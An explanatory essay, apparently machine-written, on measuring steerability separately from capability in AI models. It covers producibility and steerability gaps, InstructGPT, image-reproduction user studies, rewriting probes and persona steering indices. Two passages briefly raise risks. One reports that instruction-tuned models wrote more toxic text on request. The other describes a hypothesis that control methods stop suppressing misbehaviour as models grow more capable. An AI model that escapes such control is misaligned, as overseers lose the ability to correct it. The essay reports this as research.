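# Steerability as a measure of AI progress separate from capability

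## What steerability means and how it differs from capability

Steerability is how reliably people can get an AI system to behave as they specify, across many different target behaviours. Capability is what the system can do on a stated test, given the best available way of getting it to do it. Many published scores for AI systems do not separate the two. Most work on measuring steerability separately in language models, the systems behind chat assistants, dates from 2025 and 2026.

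Suppose an office uses a language model to rewrite its letters. The model writes good three-page formal letters and good three-line informal notes. A clerk asks for a three-line formal letter. The first attempt is formal but fills a page. When the clerk insists on the length, the model writes three chatty lines. The model can evidently write formally and write briefly, and perhaps one attempt in twenty would combine the two, but the clerk still has no dependable way to get the letter.

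Real models behave somewhat like this. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) point out that people often want a text "more formal and longer" but rarely "more formal but shorter", so tests built from common requests miss the rare combination. In their experiments, when they asked a model to make texts harder to read without mentioning formality, it also made them more formal. Results improved when they drew several answers to the same request and kept the one closest to what was asked, so the model could produce closer answers but rarely did.

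### Two gaps behind one score

A typical benchmark sends a model a fixed set of requests and counts the good answers. A bad answer can mean that the model is unable to produce a good one. It can also mean that the request failed to bring the model to a good answer within its range. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, wrote this out as arithmetic. Let B be the value, to a particular user, of the best output that could exist. Let M be the value of the best output the model can produce, and U the value of the output the user ends up with. Then:

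B − U = (B − M) + (M − U)

B − M is the producibility gap, which reflects capability, and M − U is the steerability gap. Suppose B is 10. A model with M = 9 and U = 4 has a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 5, while a model with M = 4 and U = 4 has gaps of 6 and 0. A benchmark that records only U ranks the two models as equals, although the first needs better controls and the second needs greater capability.

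M can't be measured directly because nobody can search through everything a model might produce. In practice, researchers estimate it using the best method found so far, and they may later find a better prompt and learn that what looked like an inability was a failure of steering. The boundary between capability and steerability therefore shifts with what people know about the model, which is why the definition of capability has to mention the best available method of eliciting it.

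Vafa and colleagues note that a model that can produce only one output has perfect steerability by this calculation, since M and U are always equal. Requiring many different targets excludes this case. But a target outside the model's range tests capability again, so a fair test needs widely varied targets that the model can produce.

### How a model comes to respond to requests

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers adjust these parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage treats requests like any other text, so a pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it is given.

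*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush's name and moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built by further training the same base model, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and served from 2001 to 2009. Both outputs contain the correct name, but only Tülu 3 responds with an answer.

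Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction, and it has three main parts. One is instruction tuning, which continues next-word training on requests paired with good answers. According to Lambert, it teaches the question-and-answer format and provides the basis for following instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more whole answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Unlike instruction tuning, RLHF also supplies examples of what to avoid. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and too much training against it produces answers that score well but that people don't like.

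Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program, and the model earns a reward only when the program confirms that its answer is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and applied the method to mathematics problems and to requests with checkable constraints, such as a set format. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, lists unit tests for code and exact-match checks among the usual programs. The method works well for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, but poorly for a request for tact.

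Scores do not all rise or fall together across these stages. Lambert and colleagues published results for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage, including scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and IFEval, a set of requests with constraints that a program can check.

| Stage completed | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 63.4 | 82.4 |
| Training on preferences | 59.9 | 85.0 |
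| Verifiable rewards | 67.3 | 86.0 |

The preference stage, which used a simplified method that needs no separate reward model, made the model better at meeting constraints and worse at mathematics. The last stage raised both scores. These differences are only a few points in one model, so they are limited evidence, but they are what one would expect if a model's competence and its obedience to requests can change independently.

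### From coaxing to tuning

OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. Users drew on its abilities by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted, usually by putting worked examples before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer should be exactly one word, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations that make sense. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format show that only one word is needed.

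The effect on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, was larger. With the same parameters throughout, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with several. A tester who gave it no examples would have estimated its knowledge at about a third of what it showed with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples or uses them to recognise a task it met in training. The second explanation seems more likely for WebQuestions, because a few dozen examples on other topics could hardly contain the answers.

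Larger models also made better use of the same guidance. The format that raised GPT-3's score on LAMBADA by ten points lowered the score of the smallest model in the same family by almost twenty.

Plain instructions worked less well than examples in those years. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) reports that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, did poorly with the kind of instructions that researchers write for paid human workers. Later models did far better once developers tuned them on instructions for many different tasks.

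Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the case for tuning with InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and put GPT-3 through instruction tuning and then RLHF. The contractors wrote example answers for training, ranked the models' outputs, and judged the results on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original was given worked examples, so careful prompting recovered only part of the difference.

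So a model could be more than a hundred times smaller and still serve people's requests better. The tuning also took little computation. Its two stages used about 65 petaflop/s-days for the largest model (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little extra training could not have taught it much. That argument is indirect, but one of the paper's examples gives it a little direct support. The untuned GPT-3 answered a question about a piece of code in about half of its attempts, so the tuned model was only more dependable at answering such questions.

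The comparison did not show that the small model was more capable. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a rater's preference reflects truthfulness, tone and relevance as well as how closely the output follows the request. The raters were a small, mostly English-speaking group who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Tuning also lowered scores on some standard tests. Mixing pretraining text back into the process reversed much of the decline, but the tuned models still scored below GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation.

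It also did not show that users could steer the tuned models however they wanted, because people can prefer a model's answers simply for their default style. Ouyang and colleagues observed that performance fell when a request contained several explicit constraints, such as asking for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Another result from the same paper bears more directly on steerability. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but not without that instruction. When instructed to be toxic, it wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A better default can't explain both differences, because the same model moved further than GPT-3 in whichever direction the instruction requested. The result also shows that a more steerable model is not necessarily safer, and OpenAI acknowledged that models trained to follow instructions may be easier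 to misuse.

### Other uses of the word

Most researchers who measure steerability in language models test instruction following, which is whether the output meets the explicit requirements of a request while still doing the task. This is the easiest part of steerability to test because a program can check many of the requirements.

Others use steerability to mean how well a model adopts a persona or viewpoint. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) gave models sample answers in the spirit of a particular Reddit forum, then tested them with multiple-choice questions on what that forum's members would say. The forums came in opposed pairs, such as one for parents and one for people who have chosen not to have children. The best models answered about 65% of the questions correctly, and human experts 81%. A wrong answer could mean that a model knows too little about the forum, or that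 it knows enough but fails to take up the forum's view, so the score again mixes capability with steerability.

A third group of researchers treats steerability as reaching a goal state. Chang and colleagues calculate the distance between the requested text and the actual text in a space of measurable features. Researchers who study goal-conditioned agents give an agent a goal as an input and test whether the agent reaches it. Distance from the target is a stricter standard than responsiveness, which *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures by how strongly short additions to a prompt shift a model's output. A model that overshoots every request would look very steerable if judged only by responsiveness.

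Finally, activation steering edits the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. The usual method takes the average activations for texts that show some trait, subtracts the average for texts that lack it, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. In this literature, "steerability" means how well the edit works. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested activation steering on three small models with 150 traits. Depending on the model and method, between 11% and 23% of the edited answers showed the trait and still addressed the prompt. The edit had to be strong enough to produce the trait without ruining the answer, and the strength that worked varied greatly from trait to trait.

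Such a figure measures the edit as much as the model. Activation steering, like prompting and fine-tuning, is a technique for changing a model's behaviour, and its success rate is not steerability in the sense defined above. Most users also have no access to a model's activations.

### Two open questions

Steerability may not be separate from capability. Following a request takes skill, and Chen and colleagues themselves class steerability among "higher-order capabilities". If steerability scores always rose and fell with competence scores, measuring steerability separately would add no information. Evidence that it is separate would be equally competent models that differ in how reliably they hit a target, or training that changes one score but not the other. InstructGPT and the Tülu 3 scores suggest that it is separate but don't prove it, because neither compares what a model can do with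 what it does on request on the same tasks.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* considers two hypotheses about how steerability changes as capability grows. The first is that a model can be both highly capable and highly steerable. The second is that control weakens as models become more capable and act more independently, so that methods that used to suppress a misbehaviour stop working. Each has some support. GPT-3 made better use of examples than its smaller relatives did, and a model that interprets requests more accurately should be easier to direct. But Chang and colleagues found that larger and newer models came hardly any closer to the texts people requested.

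## User studies: can people get a model to produce what it is able to produce?

To split a bad result into a producibility gap and a steerability gap, we would need to know M, the value of the best output the model could have given that user, and nobody can observe M. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by showing a person an output that a model had already produced and asking them to get the same model to produce it again. If the person failed, the reason couldn't be that the model was unable to produce the output.

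In the user studies, people tried to get ten image generators and five language models to produce outputs the models were able to produce, and they did poorly with all of them. It is less clear how much of the failure was due to the models, the people or chance.

### Why the task takes capability out of the score

In the reproduction task, the researchers decide what the person wants. Call the target image g. Let d(g, x) be the distance between g and any other image x, as human raters judge it, with d(g, g) = 0. The value of an image is then r(x) = −d(g, x), so that an exact copy is worth 0 and anything else is worth less. The rest takes three steps:

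1. The best image that could exist is g itself, which is worth 0.
2. The generator made g, so g is within its range, and the best image it can make is also worth 0. The producibility gap is 0 − 0 = 0.
3. The user ends up with an image h, which is worth −d(g, h). The steerability gap is 0 − (−d(g, h)) = d(g, h).

So the whole shortfall is the difference between two pictures, which raters can judge by looking. In the earlier notation, B and M are now equal, so if both are worth 10, a user who gets a picture worth 5 has a steerability gap of 5.

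Most image generators start from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed, and the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. The participants didn't know the target's seed. Vafa and colleagues reply that ordinary users don't know it either. They also ran a version in which people could choose seeds, and average similarity to the target hardly changed (0.674 with the choice and 0.672 without, on DreamSim, a program that scores how alike two pictures would look to a person). But choosing a seed mainly lets people keep one they like. A generator may have more than four billion seeds, so they have almost no chance of finding the target's. Part of the measured distance therefore comes from the seed, and no wording could remove it. The study has no baseline for how large that part is, which would require running the target's original caption again with new seeds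 and rating the results.

### Ten image generators

The ten generators included DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from OpenAI, four versions of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and two versions of Flux. The researchers created target images by giving each generator random captions from a public collection. They recruited 277 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants worked on 554 target images, with five attempts at each, and could revise their prompt after seeing each result. Other people then supplied 18,550 ratings.

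Raters imagined that they had been trying to get the target image and had received the participant's image instead. They said they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the images. They chose "very unsatisfied" for 27% and "very satisfied" for only 10%.

Further attempts improved the images on average, but only slightly and unreliably. Raters found the fifth image closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash, a generator from Luma Labs, with standard errors of four or five points. For the eight generators other than the DALL-E models, mean DreamSim similarity rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth, which is well beyond sampling error.

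Some of the improvement came from making several attempts rather than from learning. Anyone who makes five images and keeps the best will usually beat their first, even if they change the prompt at random. Vafa and colleagues measured this effect with a control they call blind steering. They took 100 of the participants' records and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write more detailed variations of the first prompt in each. They didn't show GPT-4o the target or any of the generated images. They then generated an image from each variation and kept the one most similar to the target.

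In the main study, a participant's best picture scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first. Blind steering, in which a program rewrote prompts without seeing any results, achieved 52% of that improvement with the same number of rewrites as a person had, and 87% with 20 rewrites. This control isn't purely random, because adding detail may help whatever the target is.

To test whether participants were simply bad at describing pictures, the study asked raters to read a participant's prompt and choose which picture it described better, the target or the one the generator had just made from it. They chose the target 54% of the time for first attempts and 62% for fifth attempts. If the generator followed prompts well, raters should choose the target well under half the time, because the generator made its picture from the prompt, while the target came from a different text. It seems that many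 participants described the target adequately and the generator didn't follow the description. The rise between the first and fifth attempts also suggests that people's descriptions got closer to the target faster than the pictures did.

### Five language models

The text version was smaller, with 62 participants and 118 targets. A language model rewrote a news headline in a particular style. The participant could see both the original and the rewrite, and had five attempts at instructing the same model to produce the rewrite. Participants weren't allowed to use words that appeared only in the rewrite, since otherwise they could have dictated it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemini Flash models.

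Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the headlines, and their average rating was 2.54, close to the midpoint of the 1-to-4 scale. In 47% of cases, with a standard error of three percentage points, they judged the last headline closer to the target than the first, so five rounds of feedback produced no measurable progress. This share ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with about 24 headlines per model, these differences mean little.

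One participant's attempts show how this can happen. The original headline was a question about what the actor James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before, and the target was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article. The model's first answer was already very close to the target, with the phrases "Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant then asked for a more artistic first half, less science, and less fancy words. The model acted on each of these reasonable requests, and the fifth headline was about a new voice exploring "depths of character".

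The ban on words makes this a weaker test than the one with images, because a person who wants "progeny" in a headline would normally type it. Some of the failures must come from having to hint at a word instead of using it, a difficulty the experiment created.

### Replacing the text box

If typing is a poor way to steer an image generator, other controls should work better with the same generator. Vafa and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model with public code and parameters. Participants typed one prompt and got a picture. In each of four more rounds, they saw two variations of their current picture and either chose one or kept the picture they had.

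The system makes a variation by altering the noise from which the picture grows. If z is the current noise and ε is fresh noise, the new noise is

z′ = ((1 − s)z + sε) / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

where s sets the size of the step. A small s gives a near-copy and s = 1 gives an unrelated starting point, while the divisor keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. It helps to take steps of different sizes at different stages, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose s for each round. They ran 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program played the user and always picked the image most similar to the target. The program that chose the step sizes never saw the target, as it wouldn't in real use. Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, a master's thesis on the same project, calls the method "Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering".

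Five hundred people then tested the interfaces, either on pictures from ordinary captions or on abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The gains below are increases in DreamSim similarity from the first picture to the last.

| How people steered | Gain, ordinary pictures | Share improved | Gain, tile patterns | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
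| Choosing among variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing, with learned step sizes | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

After the first picture, people improved more than twice as much with learned step sizes as they did by rewriting prompts, though their final pictures were far from twice as close to the target. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this doubling. On ordinary pictures it added 0.013 to the gain, barely more than the standard error of that difference. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Vafa and colleagues attribute the doubling to "simple image-based steering mechanisms" and don't mention reinforcement learning.

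The comparison was also somewhat unfair to people who rewrote prompts. People who chose among variations could keep their current picture whenever both new ones were worse, so they ended with the picture they judged best of those they had seen. People who rewrote prompts were scored on their last attempt, even if an earlier one was closer to the target. They also saw four new pictures, while the others saw eight. Since blind steering did so well just by making more pictures and keeping the best, these two advantages could explain a good part of the difference. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of pictures and let people who rewrite prompts submit their best attempt. But the generator's parameters were the same under every interface, so the extra gain, whatever its cause, came from better access to pictures the generator could already make.

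### Objections to the design

The reproduction task would still give a perfect score to a model with only one possible output. Vafa and colleagues answer that steerability is like one of the two error rates of a statistical test. It is easy to make either rate perfect by ruining the other, so researchers have to report both. To show this, they restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to three seeds, then two, then one. As the number of seeds fell, people reproduced its pictures more closely, but the generator became worse at approximating pictures from other companies' generators.

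Drawing targets from a model's own outputs works well for studying a single model, but it makes models hard to compare. The targets from a model with a narrow style will all be in that style, and people will match them more easily. Giving every model the same targets would solve this problem, but some targets would then be outside some models' range, so the score would again depend partly on capability. Greater range doesn't have to make a model harder to steer. People came closer to their targets with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, even though DALL-E 3 is the more sophisticated model.

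The results also depend on how well the participants write prompts. Vafa and colleagues intend this. They define the achieved value as what users get on average, so if typical users write prompts that don't work, the model is hard for them to steer. This definition is useful for deciding whether to give a tool to the public, but less useful for measuring a property of the model itself, because the same model would score differently with expert users.

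A larger experiment indicates how much prompting matters. Jahani, Manning and colleagues, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked people in December 2023 to reproduce a target image with either DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. Participants wrote at least ten prompts each and could earn a substantial bonus for accuracy. As expected, those with DALL-E 3 got closer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which let them split the gain from the better model in two:

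total gain = (new model with old prompts − old model with old prompts) + (new model with new prompts − new model with old prompts)

People who had the better model wrote different prompts for it, and about half of the benefit depended on that change. Strong and weak performers both benefited, so the skill wasn't limited to specialists. Some of what looks like a user's general skill is therefore knowledge of a particular model, and five attempts with an unfamiliar generator may underestimate what a regular user would achieve.

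In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, without the participants knowing. The rewriting removed a substantial part of the gain from the better model. OpenAI's API for DALL-E 3, which Vafa and colleagues used, rewrote prompts this way by default. Unless they suppressed the rewriting, their participants were steering two models at once when they used DALL-E 3. That might help explain why DALL-E 3 had the second-lowest DreamSim score of the ten models.

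One could also measure steerability without people. *GenCtrl* treats a dialogue with a model as a control process, like steering a machine, and estimates the set of outputs that the model's inputs can produce. The estimate has a mathematical error bound that depends on the number of samples. This method avoids having to choose whose prompting skill to use, but it doesn't measure whether users can get the output they want, since they may never think of the input that produces it.

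The last objection is that people may not want the things a model happens to produce. Vafa and colleagues supplied goals because people's real goals are hidden and often hard to put into words. Using supplied goals could overstate or understate the problem. Many users have no finished picture in mind and would be happy with any of a large number of images. In mid-2025, Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment that asked people to design a logo for an imaginary organisation, with no target to match. This time, changes in people's prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain from using DALL-E 3, and the model itself for over 90%. For users like these, the difficulty people had in matching an exact target probably exaggerates the problem.

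For others it may understate the problem. Ordinary captions produce ordinary pictures, and a model's typical outputs should be the easiest to reproduce. Rare combinations, such as the short formal letter the clerk wanted, will hardly ever be targets, although they are probably the hardest to steer a model toward.

### Old models

Every model in these reproduction studies is several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current models. Nobody appears to have repeated the reproduction task with newer models. A repeat would need a rule against giving the model the target, because a user could upload it to any model that accepts pictures as input, just as participants in the headline study could have dictated theirs.

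More recent user studies tend to compare interfaces. *DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people two ways to revise a text with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model: an ordinary chat, and sliders for stylistic traits that the system had discovered automatically. The study examined whether the sliders reduced perceived effort, revealed options people hadn't thought of, and made people feel more in control. These results are useful for evaluating an interface, but they don't measure how close people came to a target text. And without a target that the model is known to be able to produce, a disappointing draft could again result from limits in either what the model can produce or how well people can control it.

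## Controlled probes: how far the result lands from the request

In a user study, a disappointing output may come from the person's wording as much as from the model. A controlled probe replaces the person with a program that writes every request from a template, so the experimenter knows exactly what was requested. Formulas or a grading model then measure the output. The requests are less realistic, but the experimenter can tell how far the output missed the request and in which direction.

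Chang and colleagues built such a probe using rewriting tasks. Models have probably seen a lot of rewriting in training, so unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to explain a failure.

### Texts as points in a space

Four formulas describe each text:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which approximates a US school grade: 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.
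- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score. It rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Lexical diversity is the average length of the stretches a text runs before repeated words pull the ratio of distinct words to all words below a threshold.
- Length is the word count.

The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 over the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts. For reading difficulty, 0 means grade 2.8 and 1 means grade 12.9. For length, 0 means 78 words and 1 means 1,509 words.

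A text is now a point with four coordinates. Call the source text z₀, the requested text z* and the model's rewrite ẑ. The requested change is d = z* − z₀, the actual change is m = ẑ − z₀, and the remaining miss is e = z* − ẑ. Three numbers describe the result:

- Steering error = ‖e‖, the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the target.
- Miscalibration = |e·d| / ‖d‖², the part of the miss that lies along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. It measures going too far or not far enough.
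- Orthogonality = ‖e⊥‖ / ‖m‖, where e⊥ is the part of the miss at right angles to the requested direction. It measures how much of the actual change went sideways.

In an example with only two dimensions, difficulty and formality, the source text is at (0.3, 0.4), which is about grade 6. The request is to make it harder to read without changing its formality, so the target is (0.7, 0.4), about grade 10. The rewrite lands at (0.6, 0.6). It has moved three quarters of the way to the target on difficulty, to about grade 9. It has also become more formal, and this unrequested change is called a side effect. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Orthogonality is 0.2/√(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.55.

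A perfect rewrite scores 0 on all three. A model that returns the source unchanged also scores 0 on orthogonality, because it makes no unrequested changes, but it scores 1 on miscalibration.

### Choosing the requests

A model could do well on a benchmark of common requests by learning which changes usually go together, without being able to control any attribute separately. Chang and colleagues therefore spread their targets evenly. For each source text, they picked three of the four attributes at random and moved each up or down by between 0.1 and 0.7. The main test has 64 source texts with 32 targets each, for a total of 2,048 requests.

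The prompts used words instead of numbers, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. Before scoring, the researchers rounded the target and the rewrite to the same coarse steps, so a model didn't lose points for missing an exact number it had never seen. The standard prompt also told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Without that instruction, someone who asks for a harder text might not mind if it also becomes more formal.

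Sampling targets evenly gives a request that nobody makes the same weight as one that people make every day, so the average doesn't estimate how often users would be satisfied. It also assumes that a model can reach every target. In theory, each attribute can move independently, but there may be hardly any readable texts that are difficult and very informal and use few distinct words. If so, part of the error comes from the target rather than the model.

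### What single attempts achieved

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, so half of its rewrites landed at least that far from the target. Picking a random level for each attribute would give 0.770. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the best single-attempt result, 0.429.

Larger models came closer to the requested size of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Orthogonality, the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, hardly improved. The best median for any model was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. A change in a random direction would score roughly 0.9 in four dimensions.

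High orthogonality can result from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions, as well as from the side effects that Chang and colleagues take it to indicate. If a request asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality and the model raises only difficulty, orthogonality is 0.71, although no unrequested attribute has changed. Every request in the main test named three of the four attributes, so wrong proportions could account for a good part of the 0.718.

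The models tend to make text more formal when they make it harder to read, even if the request doesn't ask for more formality, which is evidence of real side effects. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.535 on requests that went against this tendency, such as making text harder to read but less formal, compared with 0.404 on requests that followed it. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern.

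One explanation is that models reproduce correlations found in ordinary writing, where difficult texts are often formal. But in a small analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, after researchers accounted for the source text and the instruction, many of the correlations between attributes in the rewrites had the opposite sign to those in the sources. The model seems to add some correlations of its own, though the result is preliminary and covers only one small model.

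### Better prompts, more attempts, more training

When the researchers added concrete suggestions to the prompt, such as joining short sentences, and dropped the instruction to change nothing else, the 8-billion-parameter model's median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The 70-billion version scored about the same with the standard prompt. Orthogonality stayed high under every wording they tried, including one that had the model explain its planned edits first.

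Next they tried best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers the same request N times and a program keeps the answer closest to the target. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one, so part of the apparent producibility gap was a steerability gap.

Best-of-N is a less attractive remedy. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, and choosing the best attempt automatically requires the scoring formulas. A user with no formula for what they want would have to read every attempt.

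Reinforcement learning can make the rare good answers common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the steering error as a penalty, in a simpler setting where each request called for a change in only one of two attributes, difficulty or formality. The figures below are averages over 1,024 requests on texts outside the training set, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
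|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training the model on the full error cut that error by 60%, to well below that of the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower miscalibration. Before training, miscalibration was close to 1, the score the model would have received for returning every text unchanged. It returned the text unchanged for 135 of the requests.

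Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, because the earlier average included copied texts, each of which counted as zero. Without them, that average would be about 0.17, and the trained model no longer copied anything. Side effects therefore stayed about the same, while the model made much larger and better-judged changes. Rewarding low orthogonality alone nearly eliminated sideways movement, but the model then missed the requested change by more than if it had done nothing.

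The trained model also received requests to change both attributes, which it had never practised. Before training, orthogonality was 0.114 higher when the two changes went against the usual correlation than when they followed it. After training, the difference was 0.005, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of more independent control. But most of the difference disappeared because results worsened on requests that followed the correlation, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Results improved only slightly on requests that went against it, where orthogonality fell from 0.330 to 0.317.

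One rewrite shows how a side effect arises. The trained model was asked to make a news story about the singer Natalia Kills much more informal and change nothing else. It filled the story with "like", "totally" and "you know". Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, and the formality formula counts both as informal. The same filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which added 3.9 grades of reading difficulty. Shorter words lowered the difficulty by 1.2 grades, so the text went from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. Few readers would find the chatty version harder to read, but the reading-difficulty formula counts only sentence length and syllables.

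### Are the formulas to blame?

Some of the measured side effects may not be real if the formulas measure the wrong thing. To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a judge. They showed it each original with its rewrite and asked which was harder, more formal and so on. Its agreement with the formulas ranged from 67% for lexical diversity to 84% for length, where guessing would give about 50%. This doesn't settle much, because the judge is not very reliable if it disagrees with a word count about which text is longer 16% of the time.

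Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, which tests other attributes and uses no formulas. They asked three models for texts at five levels of a quality such as humour, from none to the maximum. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged order, where 1 is a perfect match. They then repeated the test with a requested level of a second quality as well, chosen to be as unrelated to the first as possible.

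The second request often weakened control of the first. For humour in stories, Llama-11B's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. Gemma-12B, from Google, fell from 0.95 to 0.81, while Qwen-14B barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.90. Clarity and politeness interfered more with each other, and Gemma's correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35. So attributes do interfere with each other when a language model is the judge, but how much depends heavily on the pair and the model. The three models are close in size, so size can't be the main reason they differ.

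Rank correlation is also an easier standard to meet than distance. Five texts that differ only slightly in humour can be in perfect order and still all be far from the levels the user wanted.

### Personas and viewpoints

Distance from a requested persona or viewpoint has no obvious unit. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a prompt shifts a model from its usual behaviour. They gave a model one or more statements to adopt as principles, such as "I like pushing people around", then asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say other statements about the same trait. The test covered 32 traits and six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

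The answers yield a profile, which is an estimate of how strongly the model shows the trait, with its uncertainty. Let p be the profile without steering and p⁺ₖ the profile after k statements in favour of the trait. Let p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ be the profiles of a model that gives every answer for the trait or every answer against it. W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution has to shift to match another. The steerability index toward the trait is:

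γ⁺ₖ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(p⁺ₖ, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

The index away from the trait has the same form. It can be negative, because a prompt sometimes pushes a model the wrong way.

If each profile is simplified to a single number between 0 and 1, a model that starts at 0.8 for agreeableness and moves to 0.95 when prompted for more has an index of (0.2 − 0.05)/1 = 0.15. When prompted for less, it moves to 0.3, which gives an index of 0.5. The model went three quarters of the way to the upper end and less than two thirds of the way to the lower one, yet its downward index is more than three times as high. Because the denominator is the whole range, a model that starts near one end can't score high in that direction however well it responds.

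That bears on the main finding that steerability is lopsided. With a single statement, Llama-3-8B moved by 0.22 on average toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. The difference could come partly from resistance and partly from lack of room, and the index doesn't separate the two. Miehling and colleagues also report that larger models move further and need fewer statements. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama moved much further than IBM's 13-billion-parameter Granite, so in this small group the developer's training seems to matter at least as much as size.

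*VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses a similar measure, the gain over a model's default, for 32 values such as those in theories of rights and duties. It prompts models for four intensities, from strongly rejecting a value to strongly holding it. The models fall into three groups, from weakly to strongly steerable.

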